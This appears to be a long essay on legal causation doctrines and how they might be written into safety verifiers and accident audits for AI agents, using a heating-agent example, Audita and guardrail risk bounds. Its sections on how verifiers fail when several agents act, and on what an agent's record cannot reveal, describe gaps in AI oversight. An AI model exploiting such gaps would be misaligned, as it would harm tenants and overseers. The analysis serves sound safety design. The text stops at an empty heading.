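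Courts and scholars disagree about how often such cases arise. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called overdetermined harm "exceedingly rare". The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, reported that people were urging the American Law Institute to drop the rule. Its article suggested that Covid-19 might make the rule newly relevant, since patients often cannot trace an infection to one careless person. Wright and Puppe (2016) deny in *Causation* that overdetermination is rare, citing pollution and collective votes.

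### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Deleting the other cause works badly for preemption. Suppose the second fire reaches the site an hour after the lodge has burnt down. Without the first fire, the second would have destroyed the lodge, so the second camper seems to have caused the loss even though his fire never touched the building. The words "at the same time" in section 27 may exclude him, but Wright and Puppe consider them ambiguous, and timing is an unreliable guide anyway. In a well-known puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him, but the poison still did not cause his death.

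In 1959 Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different test, which Richard Wright refined in 1985 and named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. In the case of the merged campfires, the first fire, the wind, the dry wood, the oxygen and the standing lodge were together enough to destroy the lodge. Without the first fire, the rest of that set would not have been enough, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire was also a cause, because it was a necessary part of another sufficient set that included it in place of the first. Nobody has to imagine a forest with only one fire, because each set leaves the other fire out.

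The fire that arrived too late was not a cause. Its sufficient set would have to include a lodge still standing when it arrived, and the lodge was already gone. Similarly, the poison was not a cause because the traveller never drank it.

NESS also covers contributions that are too small to do the damage alone. If three directors vote for a harmful measure that needs two votes, no single vote is necessary or sufficient. But each vote forms a sufficient set with one of the others, so each is a cause. The wording of section 27 does not cover this case, since one vote alone would not have passed the measure. The section's official comments nevertheless rely on the NESS idea.

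Wright and Puppe, the test's leading proponents, disagree about some cases. Suppose one shareholder casts two votes for the measure, another casts one, and two are enough to pass it. Wright would count the second shareholder as a cause, by describing the first one's contribution as "at least one vote". Puppe would not, because the first shareholder had already supplied enough votes. Critics have called the test circular, which Wright denies. He and Puppe concede that it may be too complex to apply directly in practice. A court can leave the shareholders' case undecided until somebody brings it, but a programmer who writes NESS into a specification has to choose between Wright's reading and Puppe's.

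### The Halpern-Pearl definition, one condition at a time

Computer scientists have a formal alternative in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause, which Beckers and colleagues use in their account of harm. It takes a structural causal model whose noise values are known. Let *X* be one or more variables with the actual value *x*, and let *φ* be the outcome. Then *X = x*, rather than *X = x′*, is a cause of *φ*, rather than of some incompatible outcome *φ′*, if three conditions hold:

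- **AC1:** *X = x* and *φ* both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set *W* of variables such that, if *X* had been *x′* while every variable in *W* kept its actual value, *φ′* would have happened.
- **AC3:** *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it would satisfy AC2.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

When the two fires merge, putting out only one does not save the lodge, whatever else is held fixed, but putting out both does. The two fires together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. When the second fire comes too late, the model must include a variable for whether that fire burnt the lodge. Its actual value is "no", because nothing was left to burn. If that variable is held at "no" and the first fire is put out, the lodge survives, so the first fire alone is the cause.

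Beckers and colleagues give a military example of preemption. A drone has to decide whether to bomb a suspected rebel camp. Two camps lie close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill every refugee, and the drone cannot tell for certain which is which. It is programmed to consider only the refugees' expected welfare, so it bombs the suspected camp, which turns out to be the refugees' camp.

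The bombing was not a but-for cause of the refugees' deaths, since the rebels would have killed them anyway. Under AC2, however, we may hold fixed the fact that the rebels' attack killed nobody. If we then remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing was an actual cause. This fits the intuition of Beckers and colleagues that the drone harmed the refugees, although on their account harm also depends on the choice of a default.

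AC2 holds variables at the values they actually took, and those values exist only after the event. Before the drone drops the bomb, for example, it is not yet a fact that the rebels' attack killed nobody. To apply the definition in advance, a verifier must go through every possible course of events, assign values to all the variables in each, test the three conditions, and add up the probabilities of the courses in which the action is a cause.

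Suppose there is a 30% chance that the suspected camp holds the refugees. Bombing it then has a 30% chance of being an actual cause of their deaths but no chance of being a but-for cause, because they will all die without the attack. A specification that allows at most a 1% chance of actually causing a refugee's death forbids the attack, so all the refugees die. A specification that limits only but-for causation permits it, which gives them a 70% chance of survival. The second specification is better if the limit is there to protect the refugees. Actual causation seems more useful afterwards, when an investigator wants to know who killed them.

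The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. Deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) timed a program that searches exhaustively through the possible causes of an accident. With 8 interacting candidates it took 0.92 seconds, and with 14 it took 62 seconds, roughly doubling with each candidate added. These times are tolerable after an accident, when there is only one course of events to examine. Before the event, 20 uncertain yes-or-no facts allow about a million courses of events, and searching them all at 0.92 seconds each would take eleven days. A verifier could examine a random sample instead, but it might miss a rare course of events in which the action is disastrous.

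### A second agent and the same pipe

The rebels in the drone example are beyond anyone's control, so the drone has to take their attack as given. This reasoning becomes dangerous when the other threat is an agent that somebody could have stopped.

Suppose that on a much colder night the heating agent again plans to switch off the heating for an update. The pipe above the tenant's flat also has its own electric heater, which a second agent controls for another company and plans to switch off while electricity is expensive. Either act alone will burst the pipe, which will hold if neither happens. Each agent has a verifier that rejects any action that makes a flood more likely.

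If each verifier assumes that the other agent will go ahead, it finds that the pipe will burst anyway and that its own agent's action adds no risk. Both actions pass and the flat floods, even though both verifiers predicted the other agent's action correctly. If each verifier instead assumes that the other agent will do nothing, both actions fail the check. The flat stays dry only because both are blocked, since either action alone would have burst the pipe.

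But the second assumption is not always safe. Suppose the pipe is better insulated and bursts only if both the heating and the heater are off. Each action is then harmless by itself, so verifiers that assume the other agent will do nothing approve both, and the flat floods. Verifiers that assume the other agent will act block both actions, although blocking either one would prevent the flood.

| What each verifier assumes | Either act alone bursts the pipe | The pipe bursts only if both agents act |
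|---|---|---|
| The other agent will act | Both pass and the flat floods | Both are blocked, though blocking one would do |
| The other agent will not act | Both are blocked, as they have to be | Both pass and the flat floods |

After a flood, a court could treat both acts as factual causes, whichever kind of pipe was involved. If each act was enough by itself to cause the flood, section 27 applies, and if both were needed, each was a but-for cause. Jurors could then divide the fault between the two companies. The verifiers have no similar rule that works for both kinds of pipe.

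Limiting the probability that an agent's action is part of an actual cause would help with the first pipe. Each verifier would block its own agent's action as half of a two-part cause, even if it assumed that the other agent would act. But the same limit stops the drone from attacking when an attack is the refugees' only chance. The two cases differ in whether anyone can stop the other cause, and a specification for a single agent doesn't include that information.

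A joint specification would cover both agents. The world model would have to take the two planned actions together and return the probability of a flood for each of the four combinations: neither agent acts, only the first acts, only the second acts, or both act. The limit would apply to the combination, so only "neither" would pass with the first pipe, and every combination except "both" would pass with the better-insulated pipe.

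If several combinations pass, the designers also need a rule for choosing among them, because the limit on floods does not determine whether the update or the cheaper electricity comes first. Perhaps the update fixes a security flaw and should have priority, or perhaps the earlier request should go first.

The agents must also wait for permission. A shared register could grant requests one at a time and take each permission already granted into account when checking the next request. With the better-insulated pipe, the first request passes and the second has to wait until the heating is back on, but with the original pipe both fail. The two companies would have to agree on who runs the register and what happens when it is offline.

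Some causes will remain outside any such arrangement, such as the tenant unplugging the pipe heater to charge her phone. If the verifier assumes that she will, no action by the heating agent meets the limit, not even leaving the heating on, so the world model needs a realistic probability that she will do it. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents that can each act or not act produce about a million, unless the designers can show that most of the agents never affect the same pipe.

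### Attributing an accident to AI agents with Audita

Du and Chen designed Audita to work out which agents contributed to an accident when the agents had no joint check. Each agent signs its commands, and each command lists the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. The messages go into a tamper-evident record. After an accident, the operator defines the bad outcome precisely, for example that a robot came within half a metre of a person, and Audita traces the messages that led to it.

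Its first step, before any counterfactual analysis, is a "production gate" that removes every command whose effect never reached the outcome, including causes that were overtaken. If a robot received an order to speed up but a supervisor halted it before it moved, the gate removes that order.

Audita then applies the Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining commands and computes a degree of responsibility, following earlier work by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

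ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of commands in the minimal cause and |W| is the number of variables held fixed. An agent receives the highest value from any cause that includes one of its messages. If two commands were each sufficient, both had to be absent to prevent the accident, so each has a responsibility of one half. The three directors also get one half each, because two of them would have had to vote differently. If two commands were both needed, removing either would have prevented the accident, so each has a responsibility of 1. These figures are not shares of the blame, and an insurer could not use them directly to divide a bill.

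Audita replays the recorded events without the alleged cause and reports that cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin set in advance. It lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can report that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen prove that Audita identifies the same causes as the NESS test in models where adding a command can never prevent the outcome. They intend its findings as evidence for courts and insurers, not as judgments.

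One set of tests used a simulated factory with several robots and accidents of known structure, 300 for each type. The error is the total difference between the reported and the true degrees of responsibility:

| Type of accident | Audita | Language model as judge | Removing one command at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient commands | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second command had no effect | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
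| Overtaken command | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing order to halt | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error passed down a chain | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Removing one command at a time is the software version of the but-for test, and it fails completely when either of two commands would have caused the harm alone. The language model did badly on these cases for a different reason: it could name only one culprit. It also blamed an agent in all 300 accidents that no agent had caused, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "none", while Audita blamed no agent in any of them.

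Audita got perfect scores when checked against true answers that Du and Chen calculated with separate code and by rerunning the simulation. But those answers relied on the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. The scores therefore show that Audita applies the definition correctly, not that the definition is right or that the method would work in a real factory.

A harder test used a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen introduced faults and examined the failures. In 138 of 145, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the wrong answer if it had fulfilled its duty. Audita's average error was 0.16 without access to the correct answers. The average error was 0.59 for a language model as judge and 0.22 for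 the best alternative, which divides credit by a method from game theory. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model about two years old, and current models might do better.

Audita's advantage depends on replay. On 184 logs from an existing benchmark that cannot be replayed, a reduced version of Audita correctly identified the responsible agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for language-model judges.

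Du and Chen based their accident types on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American safety agencies. None was overdetermined; wherever several things had gone wrong, all of them had been necessary. Du and Chen included the type with two sufficient commands because lawyers and philosophers regard it as a hard case. The sample is small and contains few systems with several agents, but it suggests that accidents like the one with the better-insulated pipe are more common than overdetermined ones. For these more common accidents, the dangerous verifier is the one that assumes the other agent will do nothing.

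The method rests on three assumptions. First, investigators must be able to rerun the system exactly, with the same models and random numbers, or settle for statistical estimates. Second, all influence between agents must pass through the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside it, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it never assigned any agent too much. Third, the signing keys must stay with their owners, because otherwise a signature does not show who sent a command. Audita also requires an outcome that becomes true at a definite moment, so it cannot handle damage that builds up gradually without crossing a threshold.

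Even if all these assumptions hold, there are limits to what the record can establish. Du and Chen consider standards of breach that depend only on what an agent did and what information it had. They call such a standard sound if it clears every agent that followed its duties, and complete if it catches every agent whose wrong output caused the accident. No such standard can be both if agents that follow their duties sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the heating agent obeys every rule and calculates carefully that the pipe will hold, but is wrong. A sound standard has to clear this agent even though a complete one has to catch it. To do better, an auditor would need to know whether the calculation was correct, which means solving the agent's task again.

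In a negligence case this gap is acceptable, because a party who took reasonable care is not liable for an honest mistake. The gap matters more in a verifier that checks only whether the agent follows its rules, because the flat floods whether or not anyone was at fault.

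## How sure a court or a verifier must be

The tenant can win even if a plumber who examines the burst pipe is unsure whether it would have held with the heating on, because a civil court does not require certainty. She has to convince the jury that each element of her claim is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers the balance of probabilities. Ben-Shahar describes it as a threshold of 50%.

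The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. It normally rests on the claimant, so a jury that finds both accounts equally likely must rule for the defendant. In some cases the law reverses the burden, and the defendant must show that he probably did not cause the injury.

The threshold applies to each element separately. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that switching off the heating was careless and an independent 60% chance that it caused the flood. The tenant has then proved both elements, although the probability that both are true is 36%.

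### From a thousand nights to one flood

An expert can tell the court how often pipes burst with the heating off and with it on, but those figures don't directly establish whether a particular pipe burst because the heating was off. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, illustrate the difference with Ann, who has a headache. She is asking about the effects of a cause if she wonders whether aspirin would cure it, and about the cause of an effect if she has taken aspirin, recovered and wonders whether the aspirin was responsible.

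Suppose a large trial found that 30% of patients recover within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is like the patients in the trial, these two figures are all she needs to decide whether to take it. If she takes it and recovers, she cannot work out from them whether she would have recovered anyway. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) rejects counterfactuals for choosing a treatment but accepts that some form of them seems unavoidable for judging whether a past treatment caused a recovery.

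The trial figures do put limits on the answer about the past. The same reasoning works for the heating. Imagine 1,000 nights like the one on which the pipe burst. With the heating off on all of them, 30 would end in a flood, and with it on, 20 would. Let *x* be the number of nights on which the flat floods only if the heating is off. The totals then determine every other entry:

| | Floods with heating on | Dry with heating on | Total |
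|---|---|---|---|
| **Floods with heating off** | 30 − *x* | *x* | 30 |
| **Dry with heating off** | *x* − 10 | 980 − *x* | 970 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

No entry can be negative, so *x* lies between 10 and 30. The shutdown's expected harm, the chance that it causes a flood that would not otherwise occur, is *x*/1,000, which lies between 1% and 3%. After a flood, the court knows that the night is one of the 30 in the top row, so the probability of causation is *x*/30, which lies between 1/3 and 1.

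In general, the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR, where the risk ratio RR is the risk with the action divided by the risk without it. Here RR is 1.5, so the probability is at least 1/3. It can usually be as high as 1, unless the injury is common.

A range from 1/3 to 1 spans the civil threshold of 1/2. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) sympathise with a judge whose best evidence puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8. If the tenant has no other evidence, she loses because she bears the burden of proof, though the landlord would lose on the same evidence if he bore it.

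### The doubled risk and the single case

Experts often tell courts that a risk ratio above 2 proves causation. If the shutdown more than doubled the risk, say from 20 floods to 50, at least 30 of the 50 would be due to it, so the probability of causation would be at least 60%. If the ratio is below 2, the probability may still be above 50%, but the figures do not prove it.

A court could reject the tenant's claim on the figures alone if it knew that switching off the heating never prevents a burst. Then *x* would be exactly 10 and the probability exactly 1/3. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. No experiment can confirm it, however reasonable it seems, and it is false if the running pump sometimes bursts a weak joint.

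The doubling rule also picks out different cases from those that matter most to a verifier. An action that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million passes the court's test, although it adds only two injuries per million. Raising a risk from 40% to 60% adds 200 injuries per thousand but fails the test, because the risk has not doubled.

Evidence about the particular pipe can narrow the range. Suppose one pipe in ten runs along an outside wall, where the risk of a flood is 12% with the heating off and 2% with it on. For all other pipes, the risk is 2% either way. The average risk is still 3% with the heating off and 2% with it on. If the plumber finds that the tenant's pipe ran along the outside wall, the risk ratio is 6 and the probability of causation is at least 5/6, which is enough to prove causation. If the pipe ran indoors, the lower limit on that probability falls to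 zero.

Dawid and colleagues show that knowing how a cause works can also narrow the limits, even without new facts about the person. In one of their examples, aspirin cures headaches only by changing some measurable condition in the body. Data on each step lower the upper limit for Ann from 1 to 0.76, while the lower limit stays at 0.6.

Data on what people choose for themselves can be even more informative. Suppose that of every hundred people with headaches who decide for themselves, 12 skip the aspirin and recover. The trial shows that only 12 in a hundred would recover without aspirin. So everyone who would recover without it skipped it, and anyone who took it and recovered did so because of it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the general limits for this kind of evidence in 2000.

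All these calculations work only if the court can treat the claimant like the people in the data. Ann's taking an aspirin may be a sign that her headache is unusually bad, in which case the trial's average patient is a poor comparison. Similarly, if the agent installs updates mainly on mild nights, its records will understate what a shutdown does to a pipe in a hard frost.

Dawid and colleagues discuss a drug for which these conditions are hard to meet. The French company Servier sold benfluorex as a diabetes drug until evidence linked it to heart-valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients put the risk ratio at 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. At face value, the probability of causation for a patient who took the drug and developed the disease would be at least 68%, with a confidence interval for that lower limit from 58% to 75%. But the study's adjustments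 for other differences between patients were fairly crude. Expert testimony that the drug can cause the disease also does not by itself show that it caused a particular patient's disease.

### Why 50% is the wrong threshold for a verifier

A verifier that stopped only actions more likely than not to cause a flood would allow the shutdown on all 1,000 nights, resulting in about 30 floods instead of 20. It would also allow an action with a 49% risk of flooding.

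The court's threshold of 0.5 is less lenient than it looks because the court applies it after the injury. The chance that the same shutdown will cause a flood is at most 3% beforehand, but once a flood has happened, the chance that the shutdown caused it is at least 33%. An engineer who copies the 0.5 from a court to a verifier is applying it to a different probability.

The reason for choosing 50% does not carry over to verifiers either. David Kaye defended the threshold in 1982, arguing that it minimises the expected cost of mistaken judgments. In Ben-Shahar's illustration, a claimant has lost $100 and there is a 40% chance that the defendant caused the loss. If the court awards nothing, the expected error is 0.4 × $100 = $40. If it awards $40, it has a 40% chance of underpaying by $60 and a 60% chance of overpaying by $40, so the expected error is $48. This calculation gives equal weight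 to each dollar of error, whether the court awards too much or too little.

A verifier's two possible mistakes, allowing a harmful action and blocking a safe one, rarely cause equal losses. Suppose a flood would cost $10,000 and postponing the update by a night would cost $50. The agent should then wait if the shutdown adds more than half a percentage point to the risk of a flood. If the update fixes a serious security flaw and a night's delay would cost $500, that threshold rises to five percentage points. If the added risk falls between the two thresholds, the agent should wait in the first case and go ahead in the second.

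A verifier that approves many actions needs an even stricter limit on each one. To hold the total risk to 1% over 1,000 actions, it can allow each action only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, since 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. If this limit applies to the extra risk, each shutdown exceeds it a thousandfold, and a single night with the heating off would use up the full 1%.

It is also hard to show that a risk is so small. Even if heated pipes never burst, an engineer relying only on past records would need about 300,000 nights without a flood to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 100,000. That is one winter of records from 2,000 similar buildings. With less data, the engineer has to take the figure from the world model, and a model error that matters on only one night in a thousand could hide a risk a hundred times larger than the limit.

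### A bound on harm when theories disagree

The 3% in the example is itself an estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove several versions of their bound on the true risk, which rest on different assumptions. Suppose three theories of the building are in play, and the designers first thought them equally likely. After some weeks of data, their probabilities and predictions are these:

| Theory of the building | Probability given the data | Risk of a flood if the heating goes off |
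|---|---|---|
| Pipes in good order | 90% | 3% |
| Some joints weak | 9% | 5% |
| Loft insulation missing | 1% | 30% |

The average prediction is about 3.5%, which could be far too low if the insulation is missing.

One of their bounds assumes that observations are independent and come from a distribution that never changes. The verifier multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. Here it picks the theory that the pipes are in good order, so the bound is 3%. With enough data, the true risk cannot exceed such a bound, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed. Winter nights don't meet the assumption anyway, because the weather changes and the data depend on the agent's earlier choices.

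Without that assumption, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, 1 − δ. The simplest version divides the highest product by δ and by the true theory's initial probability. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and an initial probability of 1/3, this gives 0.027 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 1.62, which is useless as a limit, since no probability can exceed 1.

A better version ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. If α is below δ times the true theory's initial probability, the probability that the true theory is kept at every step is at least 1 − δ.

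For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0167. Setting α to 0.016 lets the verifier drop the theory that the insulation is missing, and the bound is 5%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so the verifier keeps this theory and the bound rises to 30%. A ceiling of 10% would therefore permit the shutdown at 95% confidence but not at 99%.

The guarantee covers all nights at once, so its 5% chance of failing does not grow with the number of actions. But to set α, the designers have to guess how much initial probability they gave the true theory, and if they never thought of that theory, no choice of α will help.

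Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, up to 25 times per episode. Rewards above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was small, which kept the agent safe but left it with little reward. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method in practice, at least in a setting this simple.

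Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues note that if 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, at least one explosion is about 93% likely.

### What an agent's record reveals

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on what an observer could learn about an agent from its past behaviour alone, without using a world model. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where people have watched the agent. The agent's "beliefs" about harm are then the counterfactual harms that its model implies.

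Even unlimited observation only confines that figure to a range. For the heating, the range is 1% to 3%, the same as in the table of 1,000 nights. The record reveals how often the flat floods under each action, but not which nights would flood under both. (The theorem as printed uses the probability of a good outcome where the definition of harm calls for a bad one; the range given here follows the definition.)

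An observer learns even less if conditions change. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learnt the precise effects of two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models can fit everything the AI has done so far and still lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. If the AI learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

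These are worst-case results, and knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the ranges. But a good safety record in one building is weak evidence of an agent's safety in another building with different plumbing, unless someone can show which differences matter.

### Paying for a probability

Courts have long known that the 50% threshold can let the same party escape liability every time. Suppose a manufacturer with 40% of the market sells a harmful drug that is indistinguishable from its competitors' versions. The probability that it supplied any particular victim is 40%, so it never pays damages and has no financial reason to make the drug safer. The landlord is in a similar position if the probability of causation is always 1/3.

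In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court dealt with such a case, in which a pregnancy drug called DES had injured the daughters of women who took it. The court made each manufacturer liable for every victim's loss in proportion to its market share. Shavell argued in 1985 that this kind of proportional liability gives companies the right incentive to take care, since each pays in total for about as much harm as it causes. He aimed to prevent accidents, whereas Kaye aimed to minimise errors after accidents had happened.

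Proportional liability requires a figure for the probability of causation, which the evidence may not supply. If the court knows only that the probability is between 1/3 and 1, the landlord could owe anything from a third of the tenant's loss to all of it. The shares for different causes also need not add up to the whole loss. Dawid and colleagues point out that smoking and air pollution may both have caused a man's lung cancer, so their probabilities of causation can add up to more than 100%.

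Loss of chance is a related device that courts use mainly in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a lung-cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but Washington's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Courts that accept the idea typically treat the lost chance itself as the injury, so damages here would be 14% of the full amount. The House of Lords refused to award damages for a lost chance in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay had reduced a patient's chance from 42% to 25%.

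Some scholars would go further and make people pay for the risk they create whether or not an injury follows. Ben-Shahar notes that most people compensated under such a rule would never suffer the injury, while those who did would get too little. The rule would also multiply lawsuits.

The rules can be compared over 1,000 nights with the heating off. Suppose that the shutdown in fact causes 10 of the 30 floods, but neither side can prove how many or which ones:

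| Rule | Landlord's total bill |
|---|---|
| Tenants must prove causation | Nothing |
| Landlord must disprove causation | 30 floods |
| Proportional liability at 1/3 | 10 floods |
| Loss of chance, paid only to flooded tenants | 0.3 of a flood |
| Liability for risk, paid for every night | 10 floods |

Damages for loss of chance are so small because each flooded tenant lost only one percentage point of her chance of a dry flat. Proportional liability and liability for risk both produce the right total damages, but only liability for risk can be calculated before a flood. Of these rules, it is the closest to what a verifier does, although it charges for the risk instead of forbidding it.

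### Presumptions for complex products

Another response to uncertainty is to move the burden of proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products, which now expressly include software. The claimant must at first prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once she has established that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

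Suppose the heating agent misreads weather forecasts and shuts the boiler down in hard frost. A burst pipe is typical of that defect, so the manufacturer would have to show that the pipe would have burst anyway. The manufacturer could not show that this was probable using only the figures of 3% and 2%.

A further presumption applies in technically or scientifically complex cases if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. She then need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must presume it. The court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

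The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must pass their own laws to implement it. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had yet to publish a draft. There will be no separate directive on AI liability, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

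In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposed a compromise for Britain, combining a presumption of defect with a way to share the risk in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut the presumption. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

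English courts may also relax the causal test itself. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not succeed by showing that a party's conduct probably made a material contribution to the damage. Courts already accept this in some cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence.

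### Injunctions against threatened harm

Courts sometimes decide before anyone is hurt. A claimant threatened with injury can seek an injunction, which orders a party to do something or refrain from it. If the tenant knew the agent planned to switch off the heating, she could ask a judge to forbid it.

A claimant who faces a 3% chance of a flood that would ruin her carpet would probably fail to obtain a preliminary injunction from an American federal court. She must show that she is likely to win her case and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. Here the flood is unlikely, and its damage is not irreparable, because money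 can replace the carpet.

Judges may act on a lower probability of harm if the danger is grave enough, but they disagree about how low it can be. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close and clear a chemical waste site, partly above an abandoned mine, in the village of Wilsonville because serious harm was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that a lower probability should suffice where the possible harm is extreme. A verifier has to accept that lower probability to stop rare disasters.

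Judge Richard Posner put the weighing of errors into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂,

where P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm to her if the court refuses the order, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. A verifier with a fixed risk ceiling has no term for H₂. It would reject the shutdown whether the delay costs $50 or $500, unless the designers set the ceiling with those costs in mind.

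An injunction, though, is similar in form to a specification. Federal rules require the order to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so that the defendant knows how to comply. An order not to switch off the heating while the forecast is below −5°C could go into a verifier almost unchanged. An order to take reasonable care would be too vague for either an injunction or a verifier.

The procedure is much harder to copy. Someone has to learn of the threat in time, and a tenant rarely knows what an agent will do that evening. The defendant can normally contest the evidence. A claimant who obtains a preliminary injunction usually has to provide security, which the court can use to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong. If a verifier wrongly blocks an update, the landlord bears the loss unless a contract provides otherwise.

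### When the evidence runs out

If the evidence is insufficient, the tenant normally loses and bears the cost of the flood. A verifier that cannot establish a bound below the limit blocks the action, so the burden of proof falls instead on whoever wants the agent to act.

This rule is sensible when waiting has few drawbacks and the possible harm is severe or irreversible. It works less well when inaction is also dangerous, because doubt always favours the option that needs no approval, as it favours the defendant in court. Suppose a heating system can be left on without approval but needs approval to be shut down. Uncertainty about frozen pipes then counts against the shutdown, but uncertainty about whether the running pump will damage weak joints is ignored. If both options need approval and neither can be shown to be safe, the verifier blocks both. A court avoids this deadlock because it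 can always dismiss the claim and leave the loss with the claimant.

The rule about missing evidence also affects who looks for more. Saul Levmore argued in 1990 that a high threshold gives claimants a reason to investigate. If the defendant can investigate more easily, he is the one who needs the incentive. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein proposed in 1997 to hold a party liable for uncertainty that it created or could best have prevented, which would cover a landlord whose agent kept no logs.

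A verifier that blocks uncertain actions gives the landlord a similar incentive before any flood. If he wants his updates installed in winter, he can pay for a survey of the pipes. If the survey shows that all the pipes run indoors, the shutdown adds no risk in the example and can go ahead. If one runs along an outside wall, the shutdown adds ten percentage points to the risk, and the update has to wait for milder weather.

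## Turning reasonable care and proximate cause into a written condition

After a survey of the pipes, the landlord knows how much risk the shutdown adds, but not how much risk it would be careless to take. The best-known formula for deciding that comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbourmaster readjusted the mooring lines of a barge in New York harbour. The lines failed, and the barge drifted off with five others and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee who was supposed to look after it had gone ashore the day before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and Hand had to decide whether its owner had also been careless.

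According to Hand, the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks loose, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B < PL.

Suppose a flood in the tenant's building would cost $20,000. Switching off the heating adds one percentage point to the risk, so the expected extra loss is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200. Going ahead is careless if postponing the update costs $150, but reasonable if it costs $250. A verifier can do this calculation that evening because it doesn't depend on whether the pipe bursts. P has to be the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. If the designers entered the full 3%, the formula would require the landlord to spend up to $600 to avoid an expected loss of $200.

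Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that barges were constantly moving in and out of the crowded wartime harbour, but that a bargee must sometimes go ashore. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and left open what care required at night, which might depend on the harbour's custom. He had already explained in the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that weighing such factors means choosing between things that have no common measure, and that this is why the law leaves the choice to a jury.

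### Which losses and which precautions to count

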